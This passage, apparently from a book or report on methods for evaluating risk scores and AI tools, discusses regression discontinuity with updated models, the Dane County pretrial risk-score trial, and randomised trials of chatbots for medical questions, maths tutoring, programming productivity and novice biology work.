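Regression discontinuity normally assumes that there is no interference, which is the statistical term for one person's treatment affecting someone else's outcome or treatment. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) shows how updating a model breaks this assumption. As with Scotland's SPARRA score, retraining a model on patients who received effective care can lower the scores of similar patients. Some of those patients may then fall below the threshold and miss the care because it helped the earlier ones.

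This problem probably did not affect the Wisconsin evaluation. The department retrained its models every year, but it had to wait for students to reach graduation age before it could use their records. The models that scored the students in the study were therefore trained on records of students who had been in eighth grade before any scores were available. By 2020–21, however, the training data included students whose labels schools could have seen.

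Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues propose calculating "counterfactual risks", the scores each patient would have received from every version of the model. Suppose a clinic refers patients with a risk of at least 20% and updates its model once. Two patients would each score 22% on the old model and 19% on the new one, but the first arrives before the update and is referred, while the second arrives afterwards and is not. Because they match on both scores, the second patient is a suitable comparison for the first. The researchers use such comparisons to estimate the effect of referral for each combination of scores, then average those effects over patients whose current score is at the threshold.

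This requires average outcomes to change smoothly with all the scores, not just the current one. Researchers must also work out what score a patient would have received at a different place in the queue, which is practical if the clinic keeps every version of the model and each patient has little influence on an update.

So far, Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues have tested the method only in simulations, each with 3,000 patients. When only the threshold changed, they estimated that referral raised attendance at a preventive visit by 24.0 percentage points, close to the true 24.7. When the model changed, the estimate was less accurate, at 13.2 points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 22.5) compared with a true effect of 9.0. Over 2,000 repetitions, the method still had smaller errors than four alternatives. They recommend waiting before the first update and keeping later updates small and infrequent.

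The method accounts only for interference through the scores. If a prevention clinic has few places, referring one patient may delay another's appointment, and the estimate would not include the effect of that delay.

### When the design is cheap

Stanford Hospital already had most of the data for such a study in its records. It used a commercial model that recalculated patients' risk of deterioration every 15 minutes. When a patient's score reached 65, an alert prompted the nurse and physician to meet and go through a checklist. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) compared 963 patients whose highest scores were within 7 points of that cutoff. The alert reduced the share who had a rapid-response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by an estimated 10.4 percentage points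 (0.8 to 20.1). The result is more credible because the rate of these events showed no significant jump at 65 before the hospital introduced the alert.

The benefit to patients is less certain. Staff decide when to call a rapid-response team or transfer a patient, so the meetings may have changed those decisions without improving anyone's health. The estimated change in deaths was close to zero, with an interval from 6.4 points fewer to 5.6 points more. The interval for the main result also included zero when the bands were wider than 9 points.

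A hospital or public agency can do a similar study cheaply if its software applies a fixed cutoff to a score, staff act differently on each side of the cutoff, and nobody can manipulate a score to move it across. The study also needs outcomes already on record for enough people near the cutoff, often thousands. No other programme should start at the same score, or the study could not separate the two effects. The organisation should save each score, the model version, the cutoff and what staff did, because it may not be able to reconstruct them later.

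Comparing people near a cutoff cannot show whether to extend a programme to people far below it. Kaiser Permanente had assigned a programme of follow-up calls and appointments to patients leaving hospital at medium or high predicted risk, as *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions* describes. To find out whether lower-risk patients would benefit too, Kaiser randomised 9,959 of them to the programme or usual care, according to *Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning*.

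## Pretrial release: what a risk score changes in judges' decisions

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested a risk score for newly arrested people by giving it to the judge in only half of the cases. The score changed some bail decisions, but they found no clear change in how many people missed court or were arrested again. They also had no way to learn what people held in jail would have done if released. The study of Wisconsin's dropout scores did not have this problem, because the state eventually learned which students graduated, whatever help they got.

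### The trial in Dane County

The Public Safety Assessment uses a person's age and criminal record, but not race or sex, to score the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. It also flags people with a raised risk of an arrest for violence. A formula combines these scores with local policy to recommend either a signature bond, which releases people on a promise to return to court, or cash bail, which requires them to deposit money first. The judge can ignore the recommendation. The judge's decision doesn't by itself determine who stays in jail, because some people pay their bail, and others remain in custody for another reason, such as an immigration hold.

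The first results appeared in Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. The researchers randomised cases, not judges. Court staff gave the judge the score if the case number ended in an even digit, and prosecutors had no way to influence the number. The analysis covers 1,891 people from the trial's first year and follows each for 12 months. The paper's counts give these rates and approximate intervals:

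| Result | Without the score (943 people) | With the score (948 people) | Difference in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% | +0.4 | −3.5 to +4.3 |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% | +0.5 | −3.6 to +4.6 |
| New arrest | 28.0% | 27.3% | −0.7 | −4.7 to +3.4 |
| New arrest for violence | 5.2% | 6.3% | +1.1 | −1.0 to +3.2 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The figures for missed court need extra caution because Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyse what they call a slightly updated version of the data, in which only 18% of people missed court.

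Seeing the formula's recommendation changed whom the judge required to pay bail, although the overall bail rate held steady. According to counts in an earlier version of that paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), when the formula recommended cash bail, the judge set it for 43% of people without seeing the recommendation and 52% after seeing it. When the formula recommended a signature bond, the judge set cash bail for 15% without seeing the recommendation and 11% after seeing it. The increase in the first group and the decrease in the second almost cancel out.

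The trial's final report covers cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up. According to its summary, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the score again moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new arrest, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available, compared with 58% when it was not. But 28% of all people in the group with the score had a new arrest, compared with 27% in the other group. The groups did not differ significantly in missed court dates, arrests for violence, days in jail or racial fairness.

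Danser and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that cash bail prevents little. They estimate that only about 5% of people would miss court or be arrested again on a signature bond but not on cash bail, so even perfect predictions could not have helped much. The other is that the score predicted poorly in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail, those with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores. This evidence is limited because it leaves out everyone who stayed in jail.

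### Why accuracy among released people misleads

A judge's decisions determine whose behaviour researchers can observe. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In this invented example, a score rates 500 people as high risk and 500 as low risk. The judge detains 250 of the high-risk people and releases everyone else. The first column of figures shows what researchers can see, and the other two show what might have happened if the judge had released everyone:

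| New arrests | Released people | Everyone, if 150 of those detained would have had a new arrest | Everyone, if 25 of those detained would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk score | 50 of 250 (20%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 75 of 500 (15%) |
| Low-risk score | 50 of 500 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

If 150 of the detained people would have had a new arrest, the judge used details the score lacks, such as the police account of the incident, to detain the most dangerous people, and the score is better than it looks among released people. If only 25 would have, the judge detained mostly harmless people, and the score is worse than it looks. The released people behave identically in both cases, so data about them cannot show which is true.

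No one can observe how people given cash bail in Dane County would have behaved on a signature bond. Those who pay and are released may behave differently because they have money at stake. People with high scores may also spend longer in jail before release, which leaves them less time to miss a court date. Either problem could make the score look less accurate in the final report than it is.

### Comparing the judge, the judge with the score, and the score alone

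Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing decision-makers instead of measuring each one's accuracy. They count two kinds of error. A missed risk is a signature bond for someone who then has a bad outcome, such as a new arrest. Unnecessary bail is cash bail for someone who would not have had that outcome if released on a signature bond.

Missed risks are visible in both groups, so the researchers can compare them directly. Nobody can see which bails were unnecessary, but randomisation still reveals the difference between the groups. Each group should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The judge gives each of them either a signature bond, in which case researchers see the good outcome, or an unnecessary bail. If one group has more good outcomes on signature bonds, it must have equally fewer unnecessary bails:

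unnecessary bail with the score − unnecessary bail without it = good outcomes on signature bonds without the score − good outcomes on signature bonds with it

Each term is a share of everyone in its group. In the first year's data, 52.4% of people in the group without the score received a signature bond and had no new arrest, compared with 53.1% in the group with it. The score therefore reduced unnecessary bail by an estimated 0.7 percentage points, although the rate of unnecessary bail in each group remains unknown. The same calculation for all three outcomes, using Imai and colleagues' counts, gives these changes in percentage points when the judge has the score:

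| Outcome | Missed risks | Unnecessary bail | All errors | 95% confidence interval for all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −6.6 to +8.1 |
| New arrest | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.7 | −9.0 to +5.5 |
| New arrest for violence | +0.8 | +1.2 | +2.0 | −3.0 to +7.0 |

Ben-Michael and colleagues also find no significant improvement when they use the updated data and adjust for people's characteristics. They describe their estimates as relatively precise, but the simple intervals above are wide enough to include either a useful reduction in errors or a harmful increase.

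The comparison depends on the score affecting people only through the judge's choice between a signature bond and cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that this assumption would fail if the judge told people their scores and that changed their behaviour. Defence lawyers could also have told them, since Danser and colleagues report that the lawyers saw the scores too. Imai and colleagues point out that the score might also lead a judge to change other conditions of release, such as monitoring, which could affect behaviour.

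No group in the trial had its bail set by the score alone. The researchers know what the formula recommended in every case, but not what would have happened to people the formula would have released and the judge did not. Among the cases judges decided without seeing the score, there were 89 such people, and another 195 for whom the formula recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond.

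Suppose that 130 of those 195 people had no new arrest. Following the formula would have added 130 unnecessary bails among them and prevented 65 missed risks. It would also have spared the other 89 people bail, which could have been unnecessary for any number of them, from none to all. Overall, the formula would have set between 41 and 130 more unnecessary bails than the judge, but it could have made anywhere from 24 fewer to 154 more errors in total. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate bounds of this kind and narrow them using the outcomes of similar people in the other group.

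The bounds were narrow enough to show that, for all three outcomes, the formula would have set unnecessary bail more often than the judge. It did not clearly differ from the judge in how many risks it missed. When the outcome was an arrest for violence, the formula also made significantly more errors in total. The researchers gave the same information to Llama 3, a 2024 language model, and asked it to decide each case. It also set unnecessary bail more often than the judge, though a newer model or a different prompt might do better.

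The method can assess any rule whose decisions researchers can work out for every case. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) proposes different bounds for models that no trial has tested. However, these bounds work best when the correct prediction is known for everyone, which is rarely possible in bail decisions.

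### How much each kind of error matters

Counting all errors equally treats an unnecessary bail as exactly as bad as a missed risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues make that choice explicit with a weight, w:

total cost = missed risks + w × unnecessary bails

Suppose that, in 1,000 cases, a judge makes 200 missed-risk errors and sets 150 unnecessary bails, while following a risk score would result in 160 missed-risk errors and 230 unnecessary bails. With equal weights, the judge does better, with an error total of 350 against 390. If one new arrest is as bad as four unnecessary bails, the weight on each unnecessary bail, w, is 0.25, and the score does better, with a weighted total of 217.5 against 237.5. The ranking reverses because the value judgement changes. Overall accuracy cannot show this because it always weights the two errors equally (w = 1).

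In the 2024 version of Ben-Michael and colleagues' paper, whether the judge without the score does better than the formula alone depends on the weight given to an unnecessary bail relative to the outcome bail is meant to prevent. For missed court dates, the judge is clearly better if an unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violence, the judge is clearly better if an unnecessary bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as an arrest for violence, which means that preventing one such arrest is worth no more than about three unnecessary bails. Many people would value it more highly than that, and at lower weights the data do not show which is better. The formula was not clearly better at any weight from 0.01 to 100.

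Weighting both kinds of error equally favours leniency when the bad outcome is rare. Imai and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of people would not be arrested for violence if released on a signature bond, so a rule that gave everyone a signature bond would be wrong less than 10% of the time. The judge set cash bail for about a quarter of people, and most of those decisions would count as errors. By this measure, the court should abolish cash bail, which is a defensible policy, but an accuracy figure cannot justify it.

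The method also counts cash bail as correct if the person would have had the bad outcome on a signature bond, even if bail does nothing to prevent it. Imai and colleagues estimate that 20% of people would miss court whatever the judge decided, and that some amount of bail would prevent another 13% from doing so. For the 20%, bail counted as "correct" imposes burdens without any benefit. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that separating the two groups requires stronger assumptions. Imai and colleagues had to assume that their data included everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the person's behaviour. The judge sometimes knew about people's jobs and families, which were not in the data, but allowing for some hidden influence made little difference to the results.

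### A single court and a small effect

Both papers refer to "the judge", although the final report says court commissioners made the decisions. An experienced decision-maker may already know most of what a score would add, while another might rely on it heavily. In other places, some judges follow such recommendations most of the time and others rarely (American Constitution Society, 2018). The Dane County researchers do not claim that their results apply everywhere. Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results, which are based on about 40% of the trial's cases, as an illustration of the method. Danser and colleagues are running trials in other places to see whether the same explanations hold.

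Because the same judge decided cases with and without the score, seeing scores in some cases could also have influenced the judge's decisions in others. Imai and colleagues tested whether decisions depended on how many people had scores on the previous hearing day, and found no sign that they did (P = 0.71). They warn that the test could reliably detect only a large effect, which would multiply the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7. The test also could not detect slow learning over many months.

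The first year's data were unlikely to show an effect on new arrests. With about 945 people in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a fall of roughly 6 percentage points. But the score increased the judge's agreement with the recommendation by only 5.6 points, so a fall that large would have required nearly every changed decision to prevent an arrest. If bail deters only 5% of people, the largest plausible effect is about 0.3 points, which would take about 400,000 people per group to detect. The trial is therefore much more informative about how the score changed decisions than about whether those changes reduced crime.

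Imai and colleagues also found hints that the score made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and harsher for higher-risk men, which would widen the existing gap between men and women. They stress that these results are preliminary, and the data included only 400 women. The final report found no change in racial fairness.

### Kentucky: a statewide change that faded

Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions statewide in 2011, and the law professor Megan Stevenson studied how decisions changed over the following years. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. More than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016, when judges, Stevenson said, "were going back to their prior ways."

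The effect on how many people left jail was smaller. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%. If judges had always followed the recommendations, all of these defendants would have been released, an increase of 37 points. The typical judge overruled the recommendation for about two-thirds of them. The 13-point and 4-point increases measure different things, and some people who no longer had to post bail would probably have paid it and left jail anyway.

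A statewide study includes hundreds of decision-makers and can follow them for years, so it can show judges returning to old habits. But as in other before-and-after comparisons, changes in the law or the mix of arrests could explain part of the rise or the later decline. The Dane County trial avoids that problem because it compares people from the same months. Researchers could also use it to check whether the score's effect fades, by comparing early and late cases. But a smaller effect in late cases might mean either that commissioners had stopped using the score or that they had begun to apply its logic to everyone.

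Judges in Virginia also used risk scores less over time. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that the scores led to longer sentences for high-scoring people and shorter ones for low-scoring people. It found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, partly because judges used their own discretion.

How a court presents a score may matter as much as the prediction. Albright studied a period in Kentucky when the recommendations given to judges changed but the underlying predictions did not, and found that the recommendations influenced bail decisions independently of the predictions. The Dane County trial tested the scores and the recommendation together, so we cannot tell from it which one changed decisions.

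In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that Dane County would provide the score for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the trial's final report. That removed the comparison group, so the trial cannot show whether the score's influence later faded as it did in Kentucky.

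## Chatbots and coding assistants: effects on the people who use them

People usually decide when to use a chatbot or coding assistant and what to ask it, whereas the judges in Dane County saw risk scores because their court had adopted them. The effect of these tools therefore depends heavily on how people use them. Four randomised experiments measured the effects of giving people access to general-purpose AI models. The models date from 2023 to mid-2025, and newer ones may have different effects.

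| Setting | Participants | AI models | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical scenarios | 1,298 members of the British public | GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ (2024) | Usual resources, mostly search engines | Judging the condition and what to do |
| School mathematics | Nearly 1,000 students in Turkey | GPT-4 (2023) | Notes and textbook | Practice and exam scores |
| Programming | 16 experienced developers | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet (2024–25) | The same developers without AI | Time per task |
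| Laboratory biology | 153 novices | Leading models of mid-2025 | The internet without AI | Completing a core set of tasks |

### Medical questions from the public

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a clinician. A chatbot's advice can therefore affect whether people get care.

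Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether chatbots help with that decision. They used ten medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what the person should do, for example see a GP or call an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models or whatever they normally used, which for most was a search engine, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

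The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports these results:

| Result | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose a correct course of action | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

The chatbot users did no better on either measure than people who used their usual resources. As with the physicians who had GPT-4, the models' accuracy alone poorly predicted how much they helped.

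The researchers read 30 of the exchanges closely and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect details, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that small changes in the wording of a question led to very different answers. Many answers also mixed good and bad advice, which users struggled to tell apart. Testing the models alone avoided most of these problems, because each model received the whole scenario and the researchers scored its answer directly.

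Small losses at each step can add up to a large one. In this invented example, a person reaches the right condition only by giving the model the key facts, getting the right answer and accepting it:

| Change | Gives the key facts | Model then gets it right | Accepts the answer | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60% | 95% | 60% | 34% |
| Perfect model | 60% | 100% | 60% | 36% |
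| Model asks for missing facts | 90% | 95% | 60% | 51% |
| Model also answers more clearly | 90% | 95% | 90% | 77% |

Making the model more knowledgeable barely helps, because it was already right nearly every time it had the facts. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), an AAFP commentary for family physicians, likewise concludes that chatbots need to get much better at asking questions, since patients may not know which details are relevant.

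Bean and colleagues tested people's judgement on written scenarios. Nobody in the trial was ill, so it didn't measure effects on health. Real patients can describe more than a written scenario contains and have more reason to be careful, but they may also be frightened or put off by the cost of care. The share of correct decisions also counts staying at home with a dangerous headache the same as going to hospital with a cold. To measure the effect on health, researchers would have to give a random half of people with real symptoms access to a chatbot, then count delayed diagnoses and unnecessary visits in both halves.

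Other users can gain a great deal from AI. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 medical students, in which those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students are probably better than the public at deciding which symptoms to mention and which answers to believe. The cases were also hard enough for AI to make a large difference. In one case, none of the students without AI found the right diagnosis.

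Researchers have tested newer models on similar questions, but mostly without users. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* found that only two versions, o4-mini and o4-mini-high from 2025, were better than laypeople at recognising problems that people can treat at home, and both recognised only half of these problems. The models in the Oxford trial lost most of their advantage in conversation with users, so a better score in tests without users does not show that people using a newer model would now do better than people using a search engine.

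### Mathematics practice and the exam that followed

Whether AI improved students' mathematics depended on when the researchers measured their performance. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal publication 2025) describes an experiment at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The researchers assigned about 50 classes to three groups and ran four 90-minute sessions with each class. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

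The groups differed only in the help they had during practice. The control group had its notes and textbook. A second group also had "GPT Base", a plain chat window connected to GPT-4. The third had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions. Teachers gave GPT Tutor the correct answers and a list of common mistakes.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives average scores and standard errors, from which approximate 95% confidence intervals follow. Scores here are out of 100:

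| Test | Average without AI | Change with GPT Base | Change with GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with AI available | 28.4 | +13.7 (7.6 to 19.8) | +36.1 (29.8 to 42.4) |
| Exam, without AI | 32.1 | −5.4 (−9.7 to −1.1) | −0.4 (−2.9 to +2.1) |

In relative terms, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged. The interval for GPT Tutor's effect on exam scores rules out a gain of more than about two points, so students did not learn much more with it despite their much better practice scores.

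Measuring at a different time changes the estimand, because the two tests answer different questions:

effect on practice = E[practice score with AI] − E[practice score without AI]

effect on exam = E[exam score after practising with AI] − E[exam score after practising without AI]

Nobody had AI in the exam, so the second difference measures how practising with AI changed what students could do on their own. A researcher who measured only the practice problems would have reported the 48% gain, which is a correct estimate of how AI affects students' performance while they have it but a poor guide to what they learn.

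Which estimate matters more depends on what people will do later. Suppose someone practises with GPT Base and then faces many similar problems, with AI available for a share a of them. If both effects stay the same size, the average change in score is

13.7 × a − 5.4 × (1 − a)

This is positive when AI is available for more than about 28% of the problems. An employer whose staff always have AI might therefore accept the loss of unaided skill, but a school that wants students to understand mathematics would not.

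The exam took place in the same session as the practice, so the experiment does not show how long the loss lasts. Students might catch up in the next lesson, or small losses might accumulate over years of schooling.

The researchers think students used GPT Base as a "crutch". Students mostly just asked it for the answer, which their messages show and which suggests copying. GPT Base's errors could also have harmed students by teaching them wrong methods, since it was right only 51% of the time when asked for the answer. But students did not do clearly worse on exam problems where GPT Base tended to reason wrongly about the matching practice problem.

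This evidence doesn't rule out some harm from wrong answers. The exam loss was 2.9 points larger on a problem where GPT Base always reasoned wrongly than on one where it never did, with an interval from 10.7 points larger to 4.9 points smaller. The results for GPT Tutor don't settle the question either, because it both had the correct answers and withheld them. Giving another group a chat window that always supplied a correct, complete solution would separate the two explanations.

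Students misjudged how the tools affected them. Those who used GPT Base did not think it had reduced their learning, and those who used GPT Tutor thought it had improved their exam performance.

Later work has mostly examined how to design the tools. The Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* describes a five-month programming course at ten high schools in Taipei. Students whose practice problems adapted to their performance scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam than those who all followed the same sequence. Both groups had an AI tutor, so the trial measured the benefit of adapting the problems, not the effect of having the tutor.

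Newer models may not remove the problem, because a model that is always right is even easier to copy from. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools earlier studies, found no significant difference between the effects of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 on learning, but it compared results from different studies, and both models are now old. Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning* reports a similar 2026 warning from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD illustrates its warning with the Turkish experiment, so this support is only partly independent. FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as further evidence that students use AI to avoid mental effort, but cautions that it does not settle how much this harms learning.

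### Programming with and without AI

Researchers can sometimes test the same person with and without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this with 16 software developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers maintained large, established projects whose code anyone can read, and had worked on them for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks they needed to do, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden, averaging two hours each.

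This is called within-person randomisation, and it prevents differences in ability from distorting the result. In an invented example, AI makes every task take 20% longer:

| Developer | Time per task without AI | Time per task with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 hour | 1.2 hours |
| Slow | 4 hours | 4.8 hours |

If researchers gave AI only to the fast developer and compared the two developers, AI would seem to cut the time from 4 hours to 1.2. Comparing each developer's tasks with and without AI gives the correct answer. Randomly assigning developers to work with or without AI would also give the correct answer on average, but with only eight developers in each group, one group could easily be much faster by chance.

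Becker and colleagues estimated the change in time as

E[time with AI allowed] ÷ E[time with AI not allowed] − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. Without adjustment, the difference was 34%. The tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by how long developers had expected them to take without AI. Adjusting for this is sound because developers made those forecasts before tasks were randomly assigned, but the size of the correction shows how much chance can matter with 246 tasks.

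As in the stethoscope trial, the comparison was by intention to treat, so it estimates the effect of being allowed to use AI. Developers could ignore the AI if they thought it would not help, and in the recordings the researchers examined, they did so in about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed.

Within-person randomisation works best when one task does not affect the next. If a developer learned about part of a project while using AI and then worked faster on a later task without it, the comparison would miss some of the benefit. The design also takes the list of tasks as fixed, so it leaves out the value of work that a developer would attempt only with AI.

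### What the developers believed

The developers thought AI had made them faster. Their own estimates, and forecasts by outside experts who had read about the study, all pointed the wrong way:

| Source | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

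For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed they had needed 80 minutes with it, but the measured effect implies 119 minutes. They generally judged time reasonably well, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with how long tasks took (1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none).

It is harder to judge how AI affects the length of a task than to judge the length itself, because nobody can do the same task for the first time twice. A developer who finishes in two hours with AI has to imagine how long the task would have taken without it, a potential outcome that never occurred. How hard the work feels may also mislead developers. Some said that working with AI felt easier, but work that feels easier can still take longer.

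METR (2026) notes in a later survey that people's estimates of how much AI raises productivity have tended to exceed experimental results, although it is hard to say by how much. Self-reports are still useful for learning how people use AI, what frustrates them and which tasks they choose for it.

The slowdown does not necessarily extend to programming in general. These developers knew their projects unusually well, and the AI often lacked information they took for granted. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and correcting its output. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large time savings on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and they expected more reliable models to make even the developers in this study faster.

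### When people will not work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, completed more than 800 tasks. They used the AI tools of late 2025, such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a programming task largely on their own.

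| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

These figures suggest that AI had begun to save time, though both intervals for the second trial include zero. Becker and colleagues think the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they kept certain tasks out of the experiment. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, in case the coin toss ruled out AI.

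Withholding such tasks makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 80 of them and 50% on the other 20:

| Tasks submitted | Average time saved |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 14% |
| The 80, plus half of the 20 | 10% |
| Only the 80 | 5% |

The coin toss still produces a fair comparison among the tasks submitted, but the comparison now estimates the effect on work the developer was willing to do without AI, rather than on all of the developer's work. The same problem arises when people refuse to take part, if those who refuse are the ones who would benefit most from AI. A larger sample would not fix this, because it would make the estimate more precise without changing which effect is estimated.

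Other problems weakened the comparison between tasks done with and without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers gave up on the hardest of these, the ones they finished would be easier, which would again make AI look less useful. Time also became harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

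METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made working without AI less attractive and may have contributed. Only 10 of the 16 original developers returned, so the earlier +19% and the later −18% come from partly different groups. Becker and colleagues consider the data only very weak evidence of how much faster developers had become.

A reanalysis supports their account of the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates that AI saved 6% of the time overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, which are the kind they withheld. The largest estimated saving for any one developer was 25%, but that is the highest of 57 estimates and is likely to be partly luck.

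Changing the design can solve one problem and worsen another. If researchers randomised developers instead of tasks, developers could not withhold particular tasks from randomisation. But the trial would need more participants, and even more people might refuse to join because half would have no AI at all. Shorter experiments with better pay might persuade people to go without AI for a few days. Giving everyone the same task prevents them from choosing their own, but that task may not resemble their normal work.

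Another solution is to let everyone use AI and randomise which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. They used either Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, or Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. People who refuse to work without AI can take part in such a trial, but it measures only how the newer model compares with the older one, not how much either improves on working without AI.

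Time saved on programming is a process outcome, even when it is estimated correctly. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used difference-in-differences to study 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools increased coding productivity, but only part of the gain carried through to the software that firms produced. When firms used AI agents, colleagues took longer to review new code and sent more of it back for changes. An experiment that randomises one developer's tasks would miss much of this extra work, because it falls on other people.

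### When the outcome is a potential harm

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of laboratory tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

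The researchers wanted to know whether AI could help untrained people do dangerous work, so a higher success rate would indicate greater risk. As when measuring a benefit, neither a model's score on biology questions nor a person's score on written tasks shows how much more that person can do in practice with the model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on written and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%, but the laboratory trial found no comparable increase in completed work.

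A result that is not significant needs even more careful interpretation when the outcome is a harm. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the trial did not rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of success. Participants with AI tended to get further through the individual tasks. In an analysis that the researchers added afterwards, which pooled all the tasks, AI multiplied success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4 (range 0.74 to 2.62).

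A non-inferiority test like the one in the Swedish screening trial could show that a model adds little danger, but this trial would fail such a test with a margin of 1.5 times the success rate. The trial was also too small to reliably detect even a large effect on the core tasks. By the sample-size formula used for the Kenyan trial, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would require about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

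## Updated models: what an old trial says about a new version

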